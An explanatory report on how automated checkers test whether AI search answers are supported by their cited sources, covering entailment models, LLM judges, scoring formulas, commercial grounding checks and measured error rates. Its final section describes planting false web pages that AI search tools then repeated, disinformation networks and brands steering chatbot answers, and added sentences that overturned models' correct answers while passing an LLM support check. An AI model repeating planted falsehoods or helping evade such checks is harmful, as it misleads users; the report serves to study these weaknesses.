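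Many checkers keep only the probability of entailment and treat everything else as unsupported. TRUE, the entailment model in ALCE, outputs 1 if the passage entails the claim and 0 if it doesn't. This is enough for a source-support check, but it loses the useful distinction between contradiction and a neutral result. A contradiction suggests the answer is wrong, whereas a neutral result may only mean the system linked to the wrong page.

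Entailment models have trouble when the evidence is long or scattered, partly because the standard training sets don't resemble the output of current AI systems. Ding and colleagues found that one such model was the best of eight scorers on short claims but no better than chance on one set of long answers. Doubling how much text it could read didn't help, so the failure can't be due only to passages being cut off.

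### Purpose-built checkers

MiniCheck is an attempt to fix this with better training data. Its best version has 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 11 billion for TRUE. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 generated about 14,000 training examples for it, in two ways.

The first way starts from about 400 claims on Wikipedia. One of them is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. The procedure is as follows:

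1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts, such as the stadium's capacity.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence might give an original figure of 1,500 and the other might describe a renovation that doubled it.
3. GPT-4 writes a short news article containing all the sentences. The claim and this article form a "supported" example.
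4. GPT-4 writes the article again with one sentence missing, such as the one about the renovation. The claim and this second article form an "unsupported" example.

The last step failed in 53% of cases because the shortened article still supported the claim, and the researchers discarded those examples. The remaining pairs differ by a single missing fact, so a model can't learn to mark a claim as supported merely because the article is about the same stadium.

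The second way starts from about 300 real news articles. GPT-4 summarizes a section of an article in one sentence, which becomes the claim. The researchers then delete the sentences of that section one at a time and use GPT-4 to test whether the claim still follows. They also test the claim against the article's other sections, which may support it in different words.

MiniCheck was also trained on 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset, chosen because earlier models had got them wrong. Both "contradicted" and "neutral" were counted as unsupported. The model takes a document and a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1, without giving a reason. GPT-4 supplied or confirmed most of the new labels, so MiniCheck has probably inherited some of GPT-4's mistakes about what counts as support.

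### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a source supports a claim, without special training for the task. The MiniCheck paper uses a simple prompt that contains the document, the claim, an explanation that the document must support everything in the claim, and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no".

Newer prompts are more detailed. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* offers three verdicts: "supported", "insufficient" and "contradictory". A claim with only weak support counts as insufficient. Dr.Credit's prompt has the model break the claim into its factual parts, check each against the sources and return only a score. It also forbids outside knowledge, which is essential here because a model that had learned about Eastgate's café in training might pass claim 4 because the claim is true.

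Leung and colleagues use judges that score relevance and support separately and give a reason. In their example, an answer describes a Taylor series, a tool from calculus, as a finite sum and links to a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The judge returns 1 for relevance and 0 for support. Claim 4 in the pool answer would also get 1 and 0, since page B is about the right pool but doesn't mention a café.

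LLM judges are now the usual choice in research. Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026), in *CryptoAnalystBench*, use one to extract claims and check them against nearby links, and call this kind of pipeline "industry-standard". A judge needs no training data and can output an explanation with its verdict, but Ding and colleagues note that it may not give the same verdict twice. That would make it harder for a provider to show, a year later, why its checker passed a given sentence.

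### From scores to a verdict on the whole answer

Suppose a checker that joins the linked pages gives the five claims these invented scores:

| Claim | Score | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reopened in March 2025 | 0.98 | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Cost £2 million more than planned | 0.71 | Pass | Flag |
| 3. Had 90,000 visitors in 2025 | 0.97 | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Has a new café | 0.02 | Flag | Flag |
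| 5. Free for resident children | 0.95 | Pass | Pass |

Claim 2 has a lower score because deriving it from the pages requires a subtraction. With the threshold raised to 0.8, the checker wrongly rejects this claim and catches no additional unsupported ones. According to the MiniCheck paper, most checkers give scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. A provider may therefore have less room to trade false rejections against missed unsupported claims than the adjustable threshold suggests.

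How a checker treats borderline scores can matter more. Leung and colleagues passed any claim that scored 0.5 or above, and their judges sometimes gave exactly 0.5 to mean partial support, so those partly supported claims passed. MiniCheck requires a score above 0.5 and would flag them.

The provider then has to combine the verdicts. If one flagged claim fails the whole answer, the pool answer fails because of the café. If the provider deletes only the flagged claims, the user still gets the rest. Researchers comparing systems usually calculate a percentage, and the three best-known formulas come from 2023.

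**Share of supported claims.** Min and colleagues divide the number of supported facts by the number of facts in the answer:

share = supported facts / all facts

Four of the five claims in the pool answer are supported, or 80%. A checker that scored each page separately would also reject claim 2 and report 60%. Min and colleagues checked every fact against Wikipedia, so applying their formula to linked pages is an adaptation.

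The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether a source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the sources don't conflict. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly fit these assumptions, but web answers often don't. A mistake about free swimming would matter more to a family than one about the café, but both count for a fifth of the score. The formula also doesn't penalize omissions, so a system can raise its score by stating less.

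**Citation recall.** Gao and colleagues score whole sentences. A sentence gets 1 if it has at least one link and its linked passages, joined together, entail all of it. Otherwise it gets 0. For an answer with n sentences:

citation recall = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here r₁ is the score of the first sentence, r₂ the score of the second, and so on. In the pool answer, sentences 1 and 3 score 1. Sentence 2 scores 0 because of the café, and "Enjoy your swim!" scores 0 because it has no link. Recall is therefore 2/4, or 50%. Gao and colleagues count every sentence because they found that nearly all the sentences in their answers needed a source. Leaving out the last sentence would raise recall to 67%.

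**Citation precision.** This formula scores each link. A link is irrelevant if its passage doesn't entail the sentence by itself and the sentence's other passages still entail it without that one. A link gets 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the link isn't irrelevant. Otherwise it gets 0. For an answer with m links:

citation precision = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

The pool answer has five links:

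| Sentence | Link | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | Without page A there is no reopening date and no budget. |
| 1 | B | 1 | Without page B there is no final cost. |
| 2 | B | 0 | The sentence has a recall of 0. |
| 3 | A | 1 | Page A entails the sentence by itself. |
| 3 | B | 0 | Page B doesn't mention children, and page A is enough without it. |

Precision is 3/5, or 60%. The zero for sentence 2 is harsh, since page B supports the number of visitors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for partial support.

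One short answer therefore scores 80%, 50% or 60%, and all three figures are correct. None of them measures whether the answer is useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and linking to it, which is why ALCE also measures fluency and correctness.

Later researchers have kept the formulas but changed the models and the document sources. *OpenFActScore* (2025) uses openly available models instead of the original commercial ones to calculate the share of supported facts. Leung and colleagues note that ALCE and FActScore used fixed collections of documents, whereas current pipelines follow links to the live web.

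### Checks that cloud companies sell

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell a source-support check that developers can add to their own AI products. Developers supply the answer and the source text, so they have to fetch any web pages themselves.

Google Cloud's check accepts an answer of up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) and up to 200 passages, which it calls "facts". It splits the answer into claims and returns the passages that support each one, plus a support score for the whole answer, which rises with the fraction of claims that the passages support. The customer can change the citation threshold from its default of 0.6. According to Google Cloud's *grounded generation service.proto*, a file that defines the format of the results, the system first decides whether each claim needs a check, and it gives no score to those that don't. A customer who looks only at the overall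 score could miss that part of the answer went unchecked.

Amazon's check requires the user's question as well as the answer and the source. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* lists summaries, paraphrases and question answering as supported uses. It also says that Classic, one of the two tiers, doesn't support conversation, so a customer building a chatbot would need the other tier.

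The customer can filter for grounding, meaning support from the source, or for relevance. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* requires the customer to set a threshold for either filter, which can be as low as 0. The customer can also choose what happens when an answer fails. "Block" replaces the content with a standard message, so the pool answer would lose its correct information about free swimming along with the claim about the café. "None" lets the answer through and only reports the problem to the customer. A company could therefore truthfully tell a court that it had Amazon's check switched on even if the check had never blocked an answer.

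Microsoft's check uses an entailment model, which Microsoft says it trained to label each claim as entailed, refuted or neutral because asking a language model whether an answer was grounded had missed too many unsupported claims. Microsoft's *Quickstart* lists limits of 7,500 characters for the answer and 55,000 for the sources, so a long research report would have to be checked in pieces.

The customer can choose a subject area and a task, either summarization or question answering, and both choices change how sensitive the check is. An optional feature, which Microsoft labels a preview, rewrites unsupported text to match the sources. Without it, the customer gets a yes-or-no result, the unsupported words and the proportion of the text they make up. For the pool answer, those words should be "has a new café".

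Microsoft's *Text Groundedness Detection Operations* contradicts itself about the proportion. It defines the proportion as the share of the text that is ungrounded, but then describes 0 as nothing grounded and 1 as everything grounded. The sample result in the *Quickstart* has a proportion of 1 and a positive detection of ungrounded text, so 1 must mean that all of the text is ungrounded. A developer who followed the description of 0 and 1 would build a filter that passed ungrounded answers and blocked grounded ones.

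## Measured error rates of current checkers

Researchers measure a checker's errors by running it on claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. On the best-known collection of such claims, the leading checkers of November 2026 get about one in five wrong on average. Some tend to accept unsupported claims, while others tend to reject supported ones. The same checker can also do well on one kind of answer and fail on another.

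### The same checker on different answers

Ding and colleagues at Amazon Web Services compared eight automatic scorers with human labels. Four of the scorers measure only how similar a claim is to its source, by counting shared words, comparing numerical summaries of meaning, or both. A fifth, BERTScore, matches the two texts word by word using a language model. The others are two entailment models and MiniCheck, the small purpose-built checker.

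The results are in AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the scorer gives a randomly chosen supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

Suppose a scorer gives three supported claims scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported claims scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The supported claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The exception is the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.6.

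AUROC is useful for comparing scorers because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but for the same reason it isn't an error rate. An AUROC of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of verdicts are right, and the provider still has to choose a threshold and accept the errors that come with it.

The main test used 1,610 labelled sentences from four sets of AI answers. The table gives the AUROC of three of the eight scorers.

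| Set of answers | Average length of source | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short answers) | 103 words | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 words | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 321 words | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| ExpertQA | 174 words | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

BERTScore, a much cruder tool, came first on LFQA, where the entailment model's score fell sharply. Long answers can't fully explain that drop, because the same model was the best of the eight, at 0.80, on HAGRID, a separate set of long answers that cite short quotations. Long sources are a likelier cause, but four sets are too few to be sure.

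MiniCheck was more consistent and had the highest average, though it didn't come first on any of the four test sets. All eight checkers did badly on ExpertQA, where the best scored only 0.62. Ding and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as an LLM judge, and it scored 0.73 on ExpertQA. But it failed to return a usable score for 15% of the items across the four sets, and it cost about 100 times as much.

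Picking the scorer with the best average on published tests, as a provider might reasonably do, can give poor results on new data. Ding and colleagues chose the best scorer on three of the sets and applied it to the fourth. On average, its AUROC was 0.172 below that of the best scorer for the fourth set, a larger shortfall than from using the erratic entailment model everywhere. When AttributedQA was the fourth set, this method led to BERTScore, which had an AUROC of 0.69, when another scorer would have reached 0.90. Using MiniCheck everywhere gave a shortfall of only 0.044.

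Results were similar on eight other datasets. The entailment model's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.95, and MiniCheck ranked first on four of the eight.

A good published score is weak evidence that a checker will work on a particular product. The provider has to collect a sample of its own answers with the text they cite, have people label whether that text supports each claim, and test the checker against those labels. A search engine would probably need separate samples for health questions and football scores, since a checker that works well on one may be close to useless on the other.

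### Eight LLM judges and 624 citations

Leung and colleagues, at the accounting firm PwC, tested LLM judges instead. They planted errors in about 60% of the claims in one long report with citations, which covered 25 topics such as Amtrak and Antarctic penguins. Software then split the report into 624 pairs, each with a claim and a page cited for it. Eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged whether each page supported its claim.

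There were 19 kinds of edit. Many put in a wrong date, number, person or place, or a figure off by orders of magnitude. Others turned a claim into its opposite, swapped cause and effect, or added an invented detail. One kind changed the link to a real page about something else. The subtler edits exaggerated or played down a fact, mixed truth with falsehood, presented old information as current, or applied a specific truth too broadly. In the Eastgate Pool example, playing down a fact would mean changing 90,000 visitors to "a few thousand", and applying a truth too broadly would mean saying that all children swim free, instead of only those who live in the borough.

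The judges rejected about 86% of claims with the hardest edits to spot, such as understatement, and nearly 100% of claims reversed in meaning. These rates may overstate how well the judges detect errors that models make on their own. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), such errors are harder to detect than those researchers plant, even when the two look alike to a person.

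The judges did much worse on supported claims, wrongly rejecting between 18% and 47% of them. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the judges are too strict.

Their headline measure is F1, which combines both kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2 × supported claims passed / (2 × supported claims passed + unsupported claims passed + supported claims rejected)

Of the eight judges tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 score on factual support, at 0.75 out of a possible 1, and GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest, at 0.65. This gap could be due to chance, because the test included only 115 supported claims. The 95% confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap, so the ranking is weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

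F1 also hides the rate that matters most for a safeguard, the false acceptance rate. Leung and colleagues show it in a chart without giving numbers, but the numbers can be derived from others that they publish. The labels count 18.4% of the 624 claims as supported, which makes 115 supported and 509 unsupported. For GPT-5.4-mini, with an F1 of 0.671 and a false rejection rate of 18.3%, the working is as follows:

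1. Supported claims rejected: 0.183 × 115 = 21. Supported claims passed: 115 − 21 = 94.
2. If x is the number of unsupported claims passed, then 0.671 = 188 / (188 + x + 21).
3. So x = 188 / 0.671 − 188 − 21 = 71.
4. False acceptance rate: 71 / 509 = 14%.

GPT-OSS-120B has an F1 of 0.649 and a false rejection rate of 47.0%, so it rejected 54 supported claims and passed 61. These figures imply that it also passed about 12 of the 509 unsupported claims (122 / 0.649 − 122 − 54 ≈ 12), a false acceptance rate of about 2%.

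These counts also reproduce the agreement scores that Leung and colleagues publish for the two judges, so the calculation is probably right. For the other six judges, the counts can be recovered from F1 and the agreement score together. All the false acceptance rates in the table and the false rejection rates for those six judges are derived.

| Judge | F1 (published) | False acceptance rate (derived) | False rejection rate |
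|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 14% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.72 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.71 | 5% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 3% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 | 3% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 2% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 2% | 47% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same F1, but GPT-5.4-mini passes seven times as many unsupported claims. A provider that compared them only on F1 would miss this difference.

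The test has serious limits. All the claims come from one document, and 82% of them were unsupported, a far higher share than researchers found in Google's AI Overviews. Six LLMs first labeled every pair, and a human then reviewed their decisions and settled the 115 support cases on which they had split. Two of the six, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges being tested, and Opus ranked first on support. On the split cases, Opus's F1 fell to 0.67 and GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.78.

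If 60% of the claims were edited, about 250 pairs were unedited, yet only 115 pairs counted as supported. More than half of the unedited claims must therefore have failed too, presumably because the original report cited its sources badly. These failures are included in the derived false acceptance rates but not in the high catch rates for edited claims.

### Results from late 2026

The usual benchmark for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 11 human-labelled datasets. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes it as testing whether statements are "supported by evidence documents". The leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that passes everything or flags everything scores 50%.

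In the ranking Hobbs and Hinson recorded on 15 November 2026, the top five systems scored between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five were "decision models", a new type that answers a closed question with a probability and writes no text. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines the verdicts of three models, also scored 79.5%. That score has a margin of error of about one point either way, so none of these systems is clearly ahead.

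Results varied widely around the average. The product caught 93% of the unsupported claims in a set drawn from Wikipedia but only 58% in a set of news summaries, where one of its three models alone caught 37%. The errors that only the full system caught were mostly single wrong details in otherwise accurate summaries, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. A checker that reads the whole summary at once tends to miss those. On ExpertQA, the leading systems all scored about 60%, barely better than guessing. This is worrying for AI search because ExpertQA consists of experts' questions with cited answers, which are quite similar to what a search engine produces.

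*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared a newer general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Jev, one of the five leading decision models, on 495 claims from the same collection. (Both authors work for CustomGPT.ai, an AI company.) Balanced accuracy was about the same, at 73.8% for Astra and 73.3% for Jev. Astra passed 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev passed 23.2%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But Astra also rejected more supported claims. The published totals imply false rejection rates of about 27% for Astra and 18% for Jev.

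Giving Astra a larger reasoning budget barely helped. Its false acceptance rate fell to 13.1% and its balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points. However, the prompt told the model not to write out its reasoning, and Do Rosario and Atef didn't test a prompt that invited it to.

The same version of Jev scores 78.7% on the public ranking, over five points higher than in this test. The two tests used different claims and may have worded the question differently, so scores from separate tests are a poor basis for comparing two checkers.

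*SHAM-Bench* (2026) combines FaithBench, a set of 750 summaries written by ten models, with five other datasets in which people marked the exact words that the source doesn't support. FaithBench's annotators could label those words "questionable", "benign" or "unwanted". A checker that can only label text as supported or unsupported can't make this distinction, so it puts a harmless piece of background and an invented drug dose in the same category.

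### What these rates mean for 1,000 claims

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported. A better checker that catches 90% of those but still wrongly flags 20% of the other 900 would flag 90 + 180 = 270 claims, only a third of them unsupported. Of the 730 claims that pass, 10 would be unsupported.

Users now see unsupported claims 1.4% of the time instead of 10%, which is a big improvement. But if the provider deletes everything the checker flags, it loses two good claims for every bad one. In general, if u is the share of claims that are unsupported, c is the share of those that the checker catches, and r is the false rejection rate, then:

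share of flags that are right = u × c / (u × c + (1 − u) × r)

The next table applies the measured rates to the same 1,000 claims. It is only an illustration, since the rates come from different tests, none of which used a sample of live search answers.

| Checker | Unsupported claims that pass (of 100) | Supported claims flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 | 180 | 33% |
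| GPT-5.4-mini | 14 | 165 | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2 | 423 | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14 | 239 | 26% |
| Jev | 23 | 164 | 32% |
| Hobbs and Hinson's system | 23 | 163 | 32% |

GPT-OSS-120B misses almost no unsupported claims, but it flags more than half of all claims. A provider could hardly delete that many and still have a usable product. If the provider instead sent flagged claims to a second, slower check or marked them for the reader, GPT-OSS-120B might be the better choice.

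As with trending searches and health questions, flags are less reliable where unsupported claims are rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims in the example were unsupported, 8% of the flags would be right. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports a similar effect for a simpler task, detecting references that don't exist. When 2% of references were fake, even the independent verifier with the most reliable flags was right on only about one flag in six.

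### How far people agree about support

All these error rates assume that the human labels are right. Researchers usually test labels by giving the same claims to two people and calculating Cohen's kappa, an agreement score that allows for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when nearly all the claims get the same label. In *SimInter* (2026), a paper on simulated users of recommendation systems, two annotators agreed on 93.3% of claims when labeling them only as supported or unsupported. Because both accepted almost every claim, they would have agreed on about 92% by chance, so their kappa, which corrects for this, was just 0.20.

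Agreement between people can be much better than that. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two people judged whether evidence was sufficient for 250 scientific claims and agreed with a kappa of 0.73. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, report 0.81 for two people on 300 answers, well above the agreement between people and any automated method they tried. However, their annotators judged whether answers were correct and could look things up elsewhere.

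Most of the difficulty comes from partial support. *SimInter*'s annotators could also choose "partially supported", and in 32% of comparisons one of them chose it where the other chose "supported". Splitting sentences into single claims removes some of these cases, but it doesn't help with vague language. For example, if a source says that Eastgate Pool's refit had a budget of £9 million and cost £11 million, sensible people could disagree about whether it supports the claim that the refit went "far over budget". Whichever label the dataset records, some good checkers will be marked wrong.

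People also make plain mistakes. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o and found that the judges sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, or recorded full support where there was none. When a judge and the model disagreed, a second human reviewer agreed with the model more often than with the judge.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) found the same with two older sets of news summaries. Where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both disagreed with the original label, two reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases in one set and 87% in the other. The reviewers co-wrote the paper and could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them. Even so, a checker that scores 80% on an old dataset may be somewhat more accurate than that.

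Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items. The two models' kappa with each other was 0.83, but their kappa with the human labels was only about 0.47. On one of the four sets, the models agreed with each other almost perfectly and still diverged from the human labels. Agreement between models therefore doesn't show that they can replace human labelers, because both models may make the same mistakes.

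Bad labels can also change which checker looks best. According to *AtomCite* (2026), noisy automatic labels distorted the measured accuracy of citation checkers enough to reverse their order. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that removing wrong and ambiguous labels changed the ranking of close competitors. A provider that validates a checker on its own answers should therefore have at least two people label each claim and record how often they disagree.

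### Whether better models will remove the errors

One objection to all these figures is that models are improving fast, so checkers may soon make too few errors to worry about.

There is some evidence that larger models check sources more accurately. In *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking scientific references, GPT-5.6-terra judged 100 citations more accurately than smaller models did, regardless of how much reasoning each model was allowed. In *MARCH* (2026), training raised a small model's average accuracy as a judge of factual grounding from 55% to 75%. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the sharp drop in performance that the entailment model showed on long-form question answering (LFQA).

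Stronger models should help most where the checker has to work something out. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 on judging tasks in general. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 where the text stated what was needed for the verdict, but fell behind where the verdict had to be derived, as in mathematics and logic. Checking the claim that the pool's refit went £2 million over budget also requires derivation, because the checker has to subtract one figure from another on a different page.

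Newer models are not reliably better at checking source support. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, had models judge whether cited moments in video and audio supported a claim. With a simple prompt, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 65.8%, lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's 72.9%. Valjakka and colleagues found that a judge's instructions strongly affected its errors, and that capability alone didn't determine the size of the bias, even among the most advanced models.

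Do Rosario and Atef's test also suggests that some claims are hard for every kind of checker. Astra and Jev work very differently, but both were wrong on the same 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of the 66 are probably mislabeled, and others are probably borderline. A better model can't fix those errors, because the claims have no agreed answer.

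Some errors also arise when a tool selects passages for the model to check, and a more capable model can't find support in text it isn't given. In *RefVerifier*, an open model called Nemotron 3 Ultra was right 64% of the time when given the relevant passages from the dataset, but 47% of the time when given the three passages the tool had selected.

Reasoning errors will probably become rarer, but errors caused by missing text or vague claims will be harder to reduce. Better models might also reduce the need for a check by writing fewer unsupported claims, but progress has been uneven. On the document-summary leaderboard that Hobbs and Hinson cite, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a hallucination rate of 5.6% in October 2026, lower than the rates of the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older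 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

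## False sources and deliberate attempts to defeat the check

Even a perfect checker passes a false claim that appears in the cited source, so publishing a false page is an easy way to get a falsehood past the check. People can also fool the checker with careful wording or with text that changes how a language model judges. A provider that trains its model to pass the check may fool the checker by accident.

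### The invented hot dog champion

In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested whether a single web page could change the answers AI search tools give. He describes the test in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A search specialist had told him that companies were already changing AI answers with posts on their own websites, so he published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site. It ranked him first, ahead of invented reporters and real ones who had given permission.

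Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that he credited himself with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact. Google copied his page almost word for word in both the Gemini app and AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the ranking, though Gizmodo couldn't tell whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick it up.

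Suppose an AI answer reads "Thomas Germain is the best hot dog eater among tech journalists. He ate 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International", and both sentences link to his page. A source-support check would go like this:

1. The splitter finds two claims and replaces "He" with "Thomas Germain".
2. The checker follows the link and finds a page that contains both claims.
3. An entailment model gives both claims scores close to 1, or an LLM judge marks both "supported".
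4. Both claims pass at any sensible threshold.

The answer repeating Germain's invention scored 100% for its share of supported claims, citation recall and citation precision. The mostly accurate answer about Eastgate Pool scored 80%, 50% and 60%. The first answer scored higher because the AI system copied one page closely, while the pool answer combined facts from two pages and added a claim about a café.

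Google later changed its overview to read "there are no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot dog eating". A checker that would pass the invented claim could well flag this accurate correction, because few web pages are likely to support it.

Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI Overview described an officer in Miami who directed traffic while spinning three hoops.

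Companies have more serious reasons to influence AI answers. Gizmodo reports that one brand got AI tools to describe its cannabis gummies as "free from side effects", which is untrue. Answers about hair transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts recommended companies based on press releases promoting them. A source-support check would pass these claims if the answers repeated the promotional text accurately.

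### Other false answers that match their sources

Some false pages imitate a trustworthy publisher. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR asked chatbots whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI replied that the claim came from the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated Le Point. Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots similarly repeated a quotation from a fake Romanian news report with AI-generated audio. A checker that compares a claim with a page's text can't detect that the page is falsely using another publisher's name.

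Meta AI did warn that it couldn't find official confirmation of the story about the soldiers. The warning was useful, but no page would support it because it described the result of a search. A provider that deleted every unsupported sentence could remove the warning and leave the false story in place.

Satire passes the check for the same reason a lie does. Google's early AI Overviews advised people to eat at least one small rock a day, citing geologists at Berkeley. The advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Outdated pages are a more ordinary problem, as with Copilot's answer that left Sweden out of NATO. A page can also be accurate but about someone else. If an AI system cites the website of a Hall's Bakery in another town, the claim "Hall's closes on Mondays" will match it unless the claim includes the address.

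Omissions are harder to catch because every sentence in the answer may be true. Suppose a newspaper reports that Hall's rye loaf contains no wheat flour but that the baker makes it on the same bench as the wheat loaves. An AI answer that repeats only the first half passes the check, although a customer with a wheat allergy needs the second half. The check tests only the claims in the answer, so it misses anything the answer leaves out. A check that started from the source would have to decide which omitted details matter, and that depends on who is asking.

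True statements can also mislead the model that writes the answer. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, gave 18 models questions about medical research and software security. When a model answered correctly, they added one sentence to its evidence. The sentence was meant to be true and supported by the existing evidence while casting doubt on a step in the model's reasoning. With up to ten attempts per question, the added sentences overturned an average of 54.9% of correct answers from commercial models and 80.0% from openly available ones. In one case, a true note about safe memory use led a model to call a program safe with 98% confidence, although the program had an unrelated security flaw.

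Hu and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judge whether the evidence supported the added sentences that had misled it. Luna flagged invented facts in only 11.9% of the medical sentences and 4.2% of the security ones. They also asked Luna to identify the added sentence. In 83.1% of the medical cases and 90.9% of the security cases, the sentence passed the support check and Luna failed to identify it.

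Luna had also written the sentences, so a different judge might have done better. Few real attackers get ten tries with feedback, but even without feedback, the sentences overturned between 20.5% and 83.1% of correct answers, depending on the model and subject.

### How often AI tools use unreliable pages

Published estimates of how often AI tools repeat false claims vary a lot. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, regularly asks AI tools about false claims in the news. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading tools repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for eleven tools in January 2026.

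Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to four chatbots, repeating them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. They found that 5% of the answers supported the disinformation and 8% linked to sites in the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. An earlier NewsGuard report gave a much higher rate, 33%, for claims from that network. Alyukov and colleagues criticize that report for using obscure questions and for counting answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

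The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Nearly all the Pravda links that Alyukov and colleagues found came from questions about narrow claims that reputable outlets hadn't covered. They call this lack of reliable coverage a "data void". Competitive hot dog eating by tech journalists was also a data void until Germain filled it. Southern (2026) reports another planting experiment in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*. Four English-language AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week but didn't pick up most of the other planted topics. This fits the same explanation, because an invented concept has no accurate pages to compete with.

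Results also vary by product. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested 30 questions about foreign propaganda. Chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. Google's AI Overviews debunked them in most cases, but Microsoft Bing's summaries usually did not. Google objected that such questions are rare. That is fair, but a data void is by definition a subject that few people write about.

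These rates don't measure how often a source-support check would wrongly let an answer through, because a chatbot can repeat a falsehood and link to a page that doesn't contain it, which the check should catch. Alyukov and colleagues come closest to separating those answers from ones whose sources do support the falsehood. Of their 416 answers, 21 supported disinformation, and four answers used a Pravda link as support for it and so would pass the check.

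Low-quality pages are much more common than planted ones. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, collected the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited for 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of these sources as AI-generated. A checker will therefore sometimes compare one model's writing with another's and pass any mistake they share. The 16% is not an error rate, because the detection program can be wrong and an AI-written page can be accurate.

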